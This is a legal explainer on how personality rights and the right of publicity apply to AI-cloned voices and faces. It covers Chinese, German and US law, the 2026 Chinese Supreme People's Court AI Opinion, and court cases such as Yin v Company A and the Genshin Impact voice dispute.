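# Personality rights and AI clones of the human voice and face: the law in China, Europe, Japan and the United States

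## What does the law protect when it protects a voice or a face?

Personality rights are private-law rights in attributes of the person, such as name, portrait, voice, reputation and privacy. Everyone has them, famous or not. They belong mainly to the civil-law tradition of continental Europe, which also shaped the private law of Japan and China. The nearest American counterpart is the right of publicity, which exists mainly under state law and lets people control commercial use of their name, image, voice or likeness. Both kinds of right were developed long before computers could copy a voice. Generative AI, software that produces text, sound or pictures on request, has given them new uses. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) recounts that in April 2023 a song imitating the vocals of the musicians Drake and The Weeknd, released without their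 knowledge, drew over fifteen million views on social media. People who are not famous are also targets. One lawyer received a call in a copy of his son's voice, asking for $9,000 to post a bond.

### How cloning works

Voice cloning means producing new speech or song in a particular person's voice, with a model that was trained on recordings of that person or takes one as a prompt. The model has usually been trained beforehand on many other voices. OmniVoice, the system used in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), was trained on 581,000 hours of speech and handles over 600 languages. The user supplies a text and a sample of the voice, and three to ten seconds of sample are enough. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) reports that the model needs no further training on that speaker. In one method,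 described in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), software turns the sample into a speaker embedding, a string of numbers that represents what distinguishes the voice from others. It then passes the embedding and a compressed version of the sample to a model that generates new audio. Cloning a voice this way therefore involves copying the sample, but the output is newly computed sound and may contain no fragment of any recording the speaker ever made.

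Face swapping puts one person's face onto another person's image or video while keeping the pose, expression, lighting and background of the original. *VField* (2026) does this for video with little reference material and without retraining the underlying image model, and *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026) extends the technique towards live video. The principle resembles that of voice cloning. *CA-IDD* (Rana, 2026) reduces the source face to an identity embedding, which then guides a diffusion model, a generator that builds a picture by removing noise step by step. Some methods first mask the face in the target video and have the model paint a new one into the gap. The result therefore need not contain the source photograph, but it does keep most of the target video. Unlike voice cloning, then, face swapping often copies somebody's footage, which may well belong to someone other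 than the person whose face is added. Both techniques produce a digital replica, a computer-generated voice or image of a real person that others can recognise as that person.

### What copyright, trade mark and defamation law leave out

Suppose a narrator has recorded dozens of audiobooks for a publisher. A stranger takes eight seconds of audio from one of them, uses a cloning tool to make her voice read a novel that is out of copyright, and sells the result online without mentioning her. The reading is good, and listeners who know her work recognise the voice at once.

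Copyright protects works of authorship, including the recording that supplied the eight seconds. Whoever owns that recording may have a claim, since the stranger copied part of it. But performers commonly assign the copyright to the producer, in which case the claim belongs to the publisher, who might not want to sue. The voice itself is not a work of authorship. In 1988, when the singer Bette Midler sued over an imitation of her singing, a federal appeals court wrote that "a voice is not copyrightable" because the sounds "are not 'fixed'". The U.S. Copyright Office concludes that a replica of someone's voice or image alone does not infringe copyright.

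Trade mark law, by contrast, protects the signs buyers use to tell where goods come from. In the United States a person can sometimes use it against a false endorsement, and performers have won such cases over soundalikes in advertising. But they must prove that the use was commercial and that consumers are likely to be confused about whether the performer is connected with the product or approved it. Our narrator would struggle to prove this, because many buyers do not know her name and the stranger can label the book "AI narration" or give it away. The position in China seems similar. *Protection of Voice Actors' Rights and Interests in the Context of AI*, by He, finds that Chinese trade mark and competition law protect the economic interests that sounds generate and do relatively little for the sounds themselves.

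Defamation law does not help the narrator either. *The Right to Privacy*, published in 1890 by the Boston lawyers Warren and Brandeis, explains that defamation concerns only a person's standing in the eyes of others, so a publication must tend to expose its victim to hatred, ridicule or contempt. A competent reading of a respectable novel does not do that. American law has a related claim for placing someone in a "false light", but the false impression must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, so the claim helps the victim of a pornographic fake far more than it helps the narrator. She has lost the fee for the reading and the ability to decide what her voice reads.

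### Two separate histories

Personality rights protect the person, so a clone can violate them even if no recording was copied. Some protect a specific attribute, such as a person's name or picture, and China's Civil Code applies its portrait rules to the voice by analogy. Several legal systems also recognize a general personality right, based on human dignity and freedom, which covers injuries outside the specific rights.

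The general right of personality began as an academic idea. Otto von Gierke and Josef Kohler, two of the leading German jurists of the decades around 1900, both argued for it. Kohler wanted compensation for the mental harm that a violation causes and, as Klippel describes, already addressed the personality rights of the dead. He also derived the need for a law against unfair competition from the general right. Gierke thought the general right should apply only until specific rights had developed. *Personality Rights* (Rösler 2012) records that the drafters of the German Civil Code deliberately left out a general right, and the Imperial Court later refused to recognize one. Germans instead had a right to their name and, from 1907, a right to their picture.

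German law changed on 25 May 1954, when the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) recognised a general personality right that private parties must respect. In BGH (1954), a weekly had attacked a banker over his political activity under the Nazis, and his lawyer wrote to demand a correction under the Press Act. The paper cut the letter and printed it among its readers' letters, as though the lawyer were a member of the public giving his opinion. The appeal court dismissed the lawyer's claim because it saw nothing in this that could lower him in anyone's esteem. The Federal Court restored the claim without requiring damage to his reputation or deciding whether the letter was a copyright work. It derived the personality right from the constitution of 1949, which guaranteed human dignity (Article 1) and the free development of the personality (Article 2). The court reasoned that words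 express their author's personality and that unauthorised changes to them can spread "a false picture of his personality". This reasoning carries over easily to a clone that utters sentences the person never spoke.

American law developed differently. Warren and Brandeis, writing against the "instantaneous photographs" and gossip columns of their day, started from cases in which English and American courts had stopped the publication of private letters and etchings. The judges had mostly spoken of property, yet they also protected letters with no literary or commercial value and, in one case, a mere catalogue describing Queen Victoria's and Prince Albert's etchings. The owners in such cases wanted peace of mind, not profit. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the underlying principle was "that of an inviolate personality", and that it should also protect a person's appearance, sayings and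 acts against any modern device for reproducing "scenes or sounds". They also saw that contract would not be enough. When a portrait required a sitting, the sitter could bind the photographer by agreement, but once a camera could take the picture unnoticed, the subject had no chance to make one. The audiobook narrator has the same problem, because her contract binds her publisher but not a stranger who clones her voice.

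The courts did not follow at once. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared on 25,000 posters for a brand of flour, and the next year the legislature passed a statute against such uses in advertising and trade (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining right of publicity*). Half a century later, a difficult case about chewing gum arose under that statute.

Haelan Laboratories, a gum maker, had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to use their photographs in selling its gum. Its rival Topps used the same players' pictures, and Haelan sued; no ballplayer was a party to the case. Topps argued that Haelan had bought nothing it could enforce against others, because the statute gave each player only a personal, non-transferable right against hurt feelings, and the contracts were therefore only promises by the players not to sue Haelan. In *Haelan Laboratories,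 Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc* (1953), a majority of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected this argument. It held that a man has, besides his privacy, a right in the publicity value of his photograph, and that he can grant it "in gross", that is, without transferring a business along with it. Judge Jerome Frank observed that exposure did not hurt the feelings of actors and ballplayers, who would feel "sorely deprived" if the payments for it stopped. He suggested the name "right of publicity" and thought it immaterial whether the right was called property, since to him the word meant only that courts enforce a claim worth money. Marlan treats the opinion as the first statement of the modern right, a transferable piece of intellectual property.

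### Dignity and property

The two histories led to two justifications. *The economic part of the right to personality as an intellectual property right?* (Hofmann, 2010) sets out both, along with their critics, for German and English law. The first treats control over one's identity as a matter of autonomy and dignity, so a person decides how her voice is used because it is hers in the same way her body is. The second is about value. Some of its defenders appeal to John Locke's theory that people own the fruits of their labour, so the narrator who spent years training her voice should benefit from that work. Others say that exclusive rights encourage people to do things that make them famous, or that these rights allocate fame to those who will use it most efficiently.

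Critics have attacked the argument from value harder than the argument from dignity. They say that the public makes celebrities, so "let the public reap what it has sown". Fame may also be a matter of luck. Probably no one takes up acting to earn licence fees from mugs, and fame is already a reward. An exclusive right over a name or a face can also stop other people from talking about its owner. The argument from dignity has difficulties too, mainly in explaining payment. If the wrong is the insult to the person, it is not obvious why a star whose image sells cars should recover a market fee, or why a company that has bought an image should recover anything.

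If the right rests on dignity, everyone has it, and the lawyer's son has as good a claim as Drake. His claim is weaker if the right rests on labour or market value, since he did nothing to build up his voice and nobody would pay for it. Some American states require a name or likeness to have "intrinsic value" before its owner can sue for its appropriation, though most do not.

A right based on property differs most from one based on dignity in whether it can be sold. An owner can normally sell property outright, as the Second Circuit allowed. Where the right rests on dignity, a person may permit a particular use for a fee, but German law does not let her give up the right to her own picture completely and permanently, because that would contradict the constitutional guarantee of dignity.

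Rights based on property and rights based on personality also differ, though less clearly, in what happens when the person dies. Property passes to heirs, and the U.S. Copyright Office counted 27 states in 2024 where the right of publicity survives its holder. It lasts twenty years after death in Virginia, and in Tennessee it lasts as long as someone keeps exploiting it. American privacy claims, which protect feelings, typically end at death. German law likewise holds that non-material personality rights cannot be inherited, but German courts also derive from human dignity a protection of the dead against serious distortions of their image. Relatives can use this protection to stop a publication, but not to obtain damages.

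### One right or two

Most legal systems accept both justifications to some degree and must then decide whether to recognise one right or two. Under a monist theory, a single personality right protects both feelings and earnings. A person has two rights under a dualist theory: a personal right that stays with her, and an intellectual property right in the commercial value of her name, voice and face, which can be separated from her. Hofmann reports that German courts and most German writers are monists, while a minority would prefer two rights.

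The leading monist judgment is the BGH's *Marlene Dietrich Case* (1999). In 1993, a year after the actress died, the company behind a musical about her life let Fiat use her picture and first name for a special edition of a Lancia car, printed a cosmetics advertisement with her likeness in the programme, and had mugs, T-shirts and watches made for sale at the theatre. Her daughter and sole heir sued. The court kept to a single right but found two components in it. The component that protects non-material interests is bound to the person, who cannot renounce, transfer or bequeath it. The component with financial value, which can attach to a voice as well as to a name or picture, passes to the heirs, who may use it only in line with the dead person's express or presumed wishes. Compensation for non-material harm requires a serious intrusion, but anyone who culpably infringes the financial component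 owes damages even if the interference is slight.

Some German scholars had objected that a marketable right would end up making the personality available to third parties. The court took this concern seriously but answered that, in practice, a claim for money strengthens protection. Relatives of a dead person often learn of an abuse only after it has ended, when an order to stop it is of little use. The court expressly left undecided whether a living person can transfer the commercial component.

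*Haelan* comes close to the dualist model because it recognised a right of publicity "in addition to and independent of" the right of privacy, although some American courts still use the two terms interchangeably. English law has no right under either name. Judges there protect private information and commercial goodwill through different actions, and Hofmann considers these together "something like a dualistic approach". Several English commentators find the German arrangement muddled because it mixes a human right with a property right, which makes it hard to see which one a court is enforcing. The German reply is that the two cannot really be separated, because commercial use of a person's picture very often also affects her dignity, so the law must take both into account.

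The difference between dualist and monist schemes would matter to the narrator if she had already sold her publisher the exclusive use of her voice. Under a dualist scheme, the publisher could own the commercial right and sue the stranger in its own name, as Haelan sued Topps, while she kept a separate claim for the injury to her dignity. Under a monist scheme, the publisher's position is weaker, or at least less certain, because whatever it holds remains tied to a right she cannot transfer.

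## What do China's Civil Code and top court say about cloned voices and faces?

China's legislature wrote a general personality right into its civil code, whereas German judges had to derive one from their constitution. The National People's Congress's *Civil Code of China* (2020) has been in force since 1 January 2021, and its Book Four, Articles 989 to 1039, deals only with personality rights. After a chapter of general rules, the book has chapters on life, body and health; names; portraits; reputation and honour; and privacy and personal information. The voice has no chapter of its own but appears in one sentence at the end of the chapter on portraits, which is normally the starting point for a Chinese claim over a cloned voice.

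### A separate book

Civil codes in the German tradition have no book on personality rights, and Chinese scholars disagreed sharply about adding one. China had no complete code to build on because four earlier attempts, the first in the 1950s, had failed (NPC Observer, *A Guide to China's Civil Code*, 2020). The older rules also gave little protection. Under a 1986 statute, people could object to the use of their portrait only if the user was seeking a profit.

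Liang Huixing, the best-known opponent of a separate book on personality rights, and those who sided with him held that personality comes with being a person, unlike assets such as a house or a claim to a debt. They concluded that the rules belong among the provisions on natural persons at the front of the code. They also argued that these rights matter in practice when somebody violates them, which tort law already covers. Wang Liming led the supporters of a separate book. In *Personality Rights in China's New Civil Code*, Wang and Xiong (2021) present the book as a response to people's growing awareness of their rights and to changing technology, and they argue that this seemingly technical change to the code's structure has social and economic significance.

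Opponents of the separate book had a point about arrangement, since the legislature could have placed the same articles in the general part or the book on torts. Their claim that tort law was enough is weaker. Tort law determines the consequences of violating a portrait right, but it does not define a portrait or settle whether the subject may license it and whether a photographer's copyright prevails over the subject's objection. Cloning raises all of these questions, and the separate book gave the drafters room to answer them.

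### From dignity to the voice

Article 990 first lists named rights, including those to one's name, portrait, reputation and privacy, but the list does not include voice. Its second paragraph adds that natural persons enjoy other personality rights and interests arising from personal liberty and human dignity. This general personality right serves as a fallback. If someone built a chatbot that copied a teacher's turns of phrase, opinions and memories but gave it another name, face and voice, none of the named rights would fit well, and the teacher would have to rely on the general right.

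Under Article 992, nobody may waive, transfer or inherit a personality right. That puts China closer to the German single right than to *Haelan*. Article 993 in principle lets a narrator license their voice to a publisher, but the publisher cannot buy the voice outright. The Chinese rule on inheritance is stricter than the *Marlene Dietrich* judgment because it makes no exception for a financial component. China instead protects the dead by giving close relatives a separate claim.

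For all of these rights except life, body and health, Article 998 requires a court deciding on liability to consider both parties' occupations, how far the effects reached, how much the defendant was at fault, and the purpose, manner and consequences of the act. If the audiobook narrator's case arose in China, she would have a strong case under this test, because she earns her living with her voice and the stranger sold the result. A court would have good reason to be more lenient with a pupil who, without consent, cloned a teacher's voice to read a birthday poem to the class. Because the article does not rank the factors, results are hard to predict in cases between these two.

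Article 1018 defines a portrait as the outward image of a particular natural person, reflected on some medium through video, sculpture, painting or other means, by which others can recognise that person. The test is therefore whether the public, or a relevant part of it, can tell who the person is. Even a photograph falls outside the definition if nobody could tell whom it shows. The image does not have to show a face or be recorded by a camera, so a face generated by a diffusion model is a portrait if people recognise whose it is.

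Article 1019 prohibits disfiguring or defacing a person's portrait, or forging it by means of information technology, a phrase that closely describes a face swap. It also prohibits making, using or publishing someone's portrait without consent, unless the law provides otherwise, as Article 1020 does for news reporting and some other purposes. The claimant no longer has to show that the defendant sought a profit, and she does not have to show damage to her reputation, so a flattering forgery also infringes. Under the article's last paragraph, the owner of the copyright in a portrait still needs the subject's consent before publishing, copying or exhibiting it.

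### Protection "by reference"

Under the second paragraph of Article 1023, the rules that protect portraits apply "by reference" (参照适用) to a natural person's voice. An English case summary published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, translates the phrase as "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. The legislature did not create a named right to one's voice, so Chinese courts tend to refer to "voice rights and interests" (声音权益), whereas they refer to a portrait right for the face.

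In practice, most of the rules that protect a person's face also apply to the voice. These include the test of recognisability, the requirement of consent, the ban on forgery by information technology and the paragraph on copyright owners. The last matters a good deal to performers, because owning the recordings of a narrator's audiobooks does not by itself give a publisher the right to clone her voice from them. The Beijing Internet Court reached this result in 2024 in *Yin v Company A and Others*, where a company had passed on a recording of Yin for use in a text-to-speech product.

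The "necessary changes" are less certain. People identify a face at a glance, but a voice without a name attached can be hard to place, and many people sound alike. In *Yin* the court asked whether the general public, or the public in a relevant field, could associate the synthetic voice with the man through its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. This adaptation is sensible, but the court had to make it itself because Article 1018 refers only to an outward image. Judges must also decide how far the protection extends to human mimics, who don't use technical means to forge a voice. The legislature could have settled these points by writing a voice right in full.

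Many clones do not harm the reputation of the person they copy. Article 1024 forbids insult, defamation and similar attacks on reputation, which it defines as society's assessment of a person's moral character, standing, talent and credit. Because the definition includes talent, a clumsy reading in the narrator's cloned voice might infringe her right to reputation if listeners thought the reading was her own work.

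### A policy document from the top court

None of these articles mentions artificial intelligence, and China has no general AI statute. The Supreme People's Court filled part of the gap with its Opinion on adjudicating disputes involving artificial intelligence (the 2026 Opinion), which it issued on 7 September 2026 and which took effect the same day. The court published the full text, which has 24 articles, with its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026).

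A drafting group had worked on the document since 2025. *Supreme People’s Court’s AI Policy Document* (2026), a post on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, reports that senior staff of the court's Research Office led the group and that the intellectual property division made a major contribution. The group consulted lower courts, government bodies, industry and selected scholars, but not the general public. The draft then went to the adjudication committee, the court's highest decision-making body. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that the committee went through the text word by word and had the drafters add a passage on AI versions of the dead. The drafters left out questions they could not agree on, such as whether AI output can have copyright and whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission.

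The 2026 Opinion is one of the Supreme People's Court's general documents, not a judicial interpretation. Its number begins with 法发, while those of judicial interpretations begin with 法释. Judicial interpretations have legal force, and a judge may cite them as the basis of a ruling. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor, the court chose the other form for speed, because it intends interpretations to stay in place for a long time and drafting them is often slow. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, classes the Opinion as a judicial policy document that creates no new law but carries significant practical authority. A judge can use it to explain how she reads the Civil Code, but she must base the ruling on the Code or another statute. If the Opinion is narrower than the Code on some point, the Code prevails.

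### Fault as the default

Article 3 of the Opinion applies ordinary fault liability to harm done with AI unless a statute clearly provides for presumed fault or no-fault liability. Under ordinary fault liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant was at fault. Under presumed fault, the defendant must prove that it was not, and under no-fault liability, fault is irrelevant. According to Zhao, the court explained that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is still young.

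Article 3 also lists what a judge should consider in assessing fault, including how autonomous and transparent the system is, how serious its risks are, what its developer or provider did to prevent infringement, and what was technically possible. For users, the judge considers how far they could foresee and control the damage. A person who uploads a stranger's voice to a cloning tool can foresee nearly all the relevant damage, so the fault rule will rarely protect that person from liability, though it helps companies less directly involved in the cloning.

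It matters mainly for compensation. Article 995 of the Code separately entitles victims to demand that the infringer stop and apologise. In *Yin*, decided before the Opinion, one company had bought the finished voice product at a reasonable price, believing that the seller had permission. The court found that the company was not at fault and ordered it to apologise but not to pay compensation. Article 3 does not seem to rule out the same result today.

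The burden of proof may also depend on which claim the victim brings. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company that processes personal data must prove it was not at fault. Article 3 lists that law among those the courts must apply. A recording of an identifiable voice is personal information, so a claimant who cannot examine a developer's systems might do better to add a data claim to her voice claim. The developer would then have to prove it was not at fault.

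### Article 4 on the living

Article 4 begins by requiring anyone who uses generative AI to process a particular person's name, portrait or similar attributes to comply with laws and regulations and respect public order and good morals. It then sets separate rules on likeness, voice and reputation, followed by a rule for relatives of the dead.

The likeness rule applies where someone uses AI to process a person's name, portrait or the like without her consent, generates a virtual digital figure by which others can recognise her, "and uses, publishes" it (并使用、公开). If she claims that this violated her rights in her name or portrait, the courts are to support her claim, subject to the exceptions in other laws. The Chinese comma between "uses" and "publishes" could mean "and" or "or". Article 1019 of the Code has the same comma in its ban on making, using and publishing a portrait, where only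 "or" makes sense, so either using or publishing the figure is probably enough here, but generating it alone is not enough. English readers can easily miss the requirement of use or publication, because summaries such as Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* omit it.

The voice rule instead requires someone to have used a natural person's voice as training material without consent, imitated features such as timbre, intonation and pronunciation style, and generated a synthetic voice by which others can recognise that person. These three features come from *Yin*. The rule does not require anyone to use or publish the synthetic voice.

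Suppose a man makes a face swap of a colleague and a clone of her voice, and keeps both on his laptop. Under the wording of Article 4, he has infringed her interests in her voice but not her portrait right, even though the voice's protection is supposed to derive from the portrait's. This wording is unlikely to be a mistake, because Liu (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, reports that Si Yanli, deputy head of the Research Office, presented the two rules to the press with the same difference. The gap may not matter much to the colleague, since Article 1019 of the Code forbids making a portrait without consent and a policy document cannot repeal it. She can still sue over the picture under that article. But a judge might follow the spirit of the Opinion and treat a picture that nobody else has seen as a minor matter, which Article 998 permits.

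The words "training material" (训练语料) pose a larger problem. They fit a tool whose maker trains or adjusts a model on the victim's recordings, but fit less well when the user only supplies a short sample as a prompt. The stranger who cloned the narrator from eight seconds of audio did not train anything, so the voice rule, read literally, does not cover him, even though he did what the court set out to stop. The likeness rule avoids this problem because it refers to "processing" a portrait, which is broad enough to cover both techniques.

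A defendant who relied on this gap would probably lose. Articles 1019 and 1023 of the Code apply to making, using and publishing a recognisable voice without consent, however the model works. A judge could also read "training material" loosely to mean any recording fed into an AI system. Still, the narrator's lawyer should plead the articles of the Code and cite the Opinion in support, because the Opinion alone may not cover the most common kind of clone.

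The reputation rule applies where someone operates a recognisable digital figure or synthetic voice so that it behaves improperly or makes false statements, and so lowers society's opinion of the person cloned "or others" (或者他人). The words "or others" extend the rule beyond the person cloned. If a cloned doctor falsely warns that a rival firm's medicine is dangerous, both the doctor and the firm may have a claim, since companies also have a right to reputation under Article 1024. Unlike the neighbouring rules, this one does not mention consent, so an actress who has licensed a digital double can still object if the licensee makes it say false things that disgrace her.

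### Training without a recognisable voice

Suppose a developer trains a speech model on thousands of audiobooks, including the narrator's, and none of the voices it produces sounds like her. The voice rule in Article 4 does not apply, because all of its elements must be met and one of them is a synthetic voice by which people can recognise her.

She could still rely on the Code and argue that the developer "used" her voice within the meaning of Article 1019 when it fed her recordings into the model. *Yin* gives this argument some support, because the court treated AI processing of the man's voice without his permission as the infringement. But the product in that case spoke in a voice that people could recognise as his, and the court made protection depend on that. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Article 1018, which defines a portrait as an image by which others can recognise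 someone. It is hard to see how a developer infringes the equivalent interest in a voice when no listener ever hears it. Training alone therefore probably does not infringe the interest in a voice, though the Opinion does not expressly exclude the claim.

Her stronger claim concerns personal information, which Article 6 of the Opinion covers. A developer that trains a model on information that people have made public themselves, or that has otherwise lawfully become public, generally does not infringe if it stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. If the processing has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, the developer needs consent as the law provides. To judge what is reasonable, courts consider whether the model needs the data for its function, how sensitive the data are, and what uses the person could expect when making them public.

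Some of these factors favor the narrator and others favor the developer. Her audiobooks are lawfully public, and a model whose output resembles nobody does her little direct harm. But she recorded them for people to listen to, and if she did so ten years ago, she could hardly have expected a machine to learn from them. The type of model probably matters too. A system that learns only how sentences rise and fall needs less information from her than one that stores a numerical profile of her voice, which resembles the biometric data that Chinese law treats as sensitive. If she expressly refuses, a developer that later trains on her recordings can no longer rely on the general rule.

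If the model can reproduce her voice on request but nobody has yet asked it to, the voice rule still does not apply, because no synthetic voice exists. However, Article 995 lets the victim of a violation demand the "elimination of the danger" as well as an end to the infringement. A court could treat the model's ability to reproduce her voice as such a danger and order the developer to remove or block it before anyone makes a clone. That would stretch the article, which is written for cases where someone has already infringed a personality right. Her claim would be stronger if she could show that the training had already breached the rules on personal information.

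## How have Chinese courts decided voice-cloning cases?

The Beijing Internet Court, which hears disputes that arise online, gave China's first judgment on an AI-cloned voice in *Yin v Company A and Others* on 23 April 2024. Courts have mostly followed its reasoning since, but a court in Chengdu dismissed a fairly similar claim eight months later. Both courts asked whether people could recognise the speaker, but they disagreed about which people had to be able to do so. Neither had to decide how a speaker with no public profile could prove that they were recognisable.

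### One recording, five companies

Yin, a professional voice actor, recorded audio for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company supplied the audio to a software company and allowed it to use, copy and modify the data for commercial or non-commercial purposes, according to the translated terms in China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical*. The software company used one of the recordings to build a text-to-speech product that could read out any text in Yin's voice, and sold it on a third company's cloud platform. A fourth company ordered the product for a fifth, which ran a dubbing platform and offered the voice to its users unaltered.

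Nobody had asked Yin for permission to use the voice. SLW's *China's Beijing Internet Court Recognizes Personality Rights in Generative AI Case* reports that a friend alerted Yin. *Court hears nation's first AI voice rights case* (Cao, 2023) reports that in May 2023 Yin found the voice in many online audiobooks for which Yin had signed no contract. Users of short-video apps had also dubbed their clips with it. Yin traced these clips to the dubbing platform, and the platform's purchase led to the software company and the original recording. Yin sued all five companies, and WIPO's summary puts the claim at 600,000 yuan.

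### Recognition, copyright and fault

*涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), the Beijing Internet Court's collection of its own AI cases, sets out the court's reasoning. The court first reasoned that a natural voice is unique and stable enough to call a particular person to mind. It held that a voice is recognisable if others who have listened to it repeatedly or over a long period can identify the speaker from it. This definition helps speakers who are not famous, because it assumes that the listener already knows the voice.

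The court then extended the protection to synthetic voices that the general public, or the public in a relevant field, can connect with the speaker. The judges found that Yin's clone met this test because the software company had made it using only Yin's recordings, and because the clone and Yin's voice, when played in court, were highly consistent in timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. Neither fact directly shows that any part of the public knew Yin's voice, but the judges had little reason to examine that question because the source of the clone was not in doubt.

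The media and software companies relied on the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that this copyright did not include a right to let others use Yin's voice with AI. The owner of a recording can copy and sell the performance it contains, whereas a clone produces performances that the actor never gave. The licence's broad wording made no difference, because the media company could not pass on a permission it did not have.

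The five companies then fared differently:

| Company | Its part | Apology | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media company | Owned the recordings and licensed them for AI use | No | 250,000 yuan, jointly with the software company |
| Software company | Made and sold the synthetic voice | Yes | 250,000 yuan, jointly with the media company |
| Cloud company | Ran the platform where the voice was on sale | No | None |
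| Purchasing company | Ordered the voice for the dubbing platform | No | None |
| Dubbing platform | Offered the voice to its users | Yes | None |

Damages depended on fault. The media and software companies were at fault because they exploited the voice without Yin's permission. The dubbing platform, as a good-faith buyer, owed only an apology. The media company had to pay but not apologise, probably because Yin had demanded an apology only from the software company and the platform. The court did not order the defendants to stop the infringement because the product was already off the market. It set damages at 250,000 yuan after considering the circumstances of the infringement, the value of similar products and the number of plays.

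The official accounts differ on who infringed. The Beijing court's summary names only the media and software companies, whereas the Supreme People's Court's version holds that all five defendants infringed. The second version better explains why an innocent platform had to apologise. Under that version, later victims could also ask a court to stop an innocent host or buyer from using a clone, even if they cannot recover money from that host or buyer.

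None of the companies appealed. On 26 May 2025 the Supreme People's Court included *Yin* among its typical cases for the Civil Code's fifth anniversary. Typical cases guide later courts but do not bind them. *Yin* has been unusually influential, since the 2026 Opinion adopted its three vocal features.

### The claim that failed

In December 2024 the Chengdu Railway Transport No. 1 Primary Court ruled against another professional voice actor. According to Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, he had steady work in advertising, audiobooks and corporate videos but was not a celebrity. He had found a voice called "Meng Shuai" in the defendant's app and thought it sounded very much like his own. His four voiceprint reports, which compare measurable features of two voices, put the similarity at between 88 and 95 per cent. The defendant's two reports put it at 63 and 65 per cent. The defendant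 argued that its model had created a new voice from open-source or licensed data, and that ordinary users would not think of him when they heard it.

The judges listened to the samples and heard a resemblance. But they found neither voice distinctive enough for the general public to associate the AI voice with the actor, and they gave no weight to the voiceprint evidence. They held that the actor had to tolerate a reasonable degree of similarity unless he could prove infringement. He did not appeal.

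The decision differs from *Yin* partly because the facts differ. The software company in Beijing had used only Yin's recordings, but nobody established whose recordings had gone into "Meng Shuai", and the Chengdu court did not make the defendant disclose them. A duty to tolerate similarity makes sense when the similarity is a coincidence, because many people sound alike and a developer that has never used a man's recordings should not have to withdraw a voice that happens to resemble his. But the court applied this duty without finding out whether the resemblance was a coincidence.

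The court also narrowed the legal test. Under *Yin* it is enough if the public in a relevant field can recognise the speaker, and the Chengdu actor had argued that advertisers and production companies knew his voice. The court asked only about the general public. This came close to reserving protection for celebrities, which is hard to reconcile with a Code that gives personality rights to everyone. The result is easier to defend than the reasoning, because the actor might also have lost under *Yin* if he could not show that anyone in the trade recognised him in "Meng Shuai". Five months later the Supreme People's Court endorsed the wider wording by selecting *Yin*, so a judge now has good grounds not to follow Chengdu on this point.

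### A lecturer, a former employee and a video game

In another case from the Beijing Internet Court's collection, Li, who is well known in education and parenting, sued over a cloned voice. An online shop had sold family-education books through videos that combined footage of Li's lectures with a synthetic voice. The court again found the timbre, intonation and pronunciation style highly consistent with Li's. It added that Li's reputation in the field and the subject of the books made viewers more likely to connect the voice with Li. The court thus applied the *Yin* test while also considering context, which pointed to Li unusually strongly because viewers could see Li's face while they listened. A sales influencer had posted the videos, but the court held the shop's operator jointly liable because it had commissioned the promotion and could have checked whether Li had agreed to it.

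A court in Hangzhou's Binjiang district applied the same reasoning to an employer. *离职员工的声音被AI化用于虚拟角色配音* (Luo, 2026) describes the case of Zhou, who worked for a culture company as a "virtual artist" and had signed over the intellectual property in that work. In 2023 the company had Zhou record material for AI training, saying it urgently needed the recordings for an internal test. Zhou asked about a contract and a fee but got no clear answer. After Zhou left in September 2024, the company used the cloned voice for a virtual character in livestreams, shopping-centre displays and items on the games platform Steam. It argued, much as the media company had in *Yin*, that it owned the recordings. The court ruled that a clause about intellectual property does not cover personality interests. It ordered the company to stop, apologise in writing and pay 20,000 yuan of the 100,000 Zhou had claimed.

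The company behind the game *Genshin Impact* sued the operator of an AI voice changer in Shanghai's Pudong New Area. The operator charged users for 63 of the game's character voices. Like Li and Zhou, the company did not face a stranger's denial that it had used the voices, because the operator admitted training its model on the game's audio, mixed with other material. The operator objected that the law protects only the distinctive voices of identifiable human beings. But the company relied on unfair competition law, so the question was whether players associated the voices with the game. The court found that they did and awarded 750,000 yuan, which also covered copyright infringement and legal costs.

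Han and Yang (2026), in *“克隆”游戏《原神》角色声音被判罚 AI变声服务如何越了界？*, report two reasons the company could claim rights in voices that actors had performed. The designers had decided each character's traits before the actors became involved, and the actors had transferred the property interests in their work by contract.

Xu Hongtao, a judge in the Pudong court's intellectual property division, said that protecting the characters' voices as commercial signs does not conflict with the actors' personality rights. Xu added that businesses may still imitate general ways of speaking and basic vocal qualities.

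### Proving recognition for a little-known speaker

A Shanghai case that ended on 29 September 2026 shows how hard it can be to prove voice cloning when the speaker is little known and the company denies copying her. The claimant, whom the reports call Wang, earned money by publishing voice work on an app. In January 2025 a friend heard a voice congratulating users on winning prizes in a company's promotional campaign and asked Wang whether she had made an advertisement. She had not, so she had a notary preserve the audio and sued for 300,000 yuan. The company admitted that its AI had generated the voice but said it could not identify the source material because the responsible employees had left.

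The friend's question is good evidence of recognition, since the friend was not listening for Wang's voice and nobody had suggested it. But one friend does not represent the public, and may want to help Wang. Legal Daily's *声音被“偷”了，如何证明“声音是我的”？* (2026) reports that the trial court found the resemblance close enough to mislead the public, "especially" her relatives and friends. Nearly everyone has relatives and friends who know their voice, so this approach opens the claim to people with no audience.

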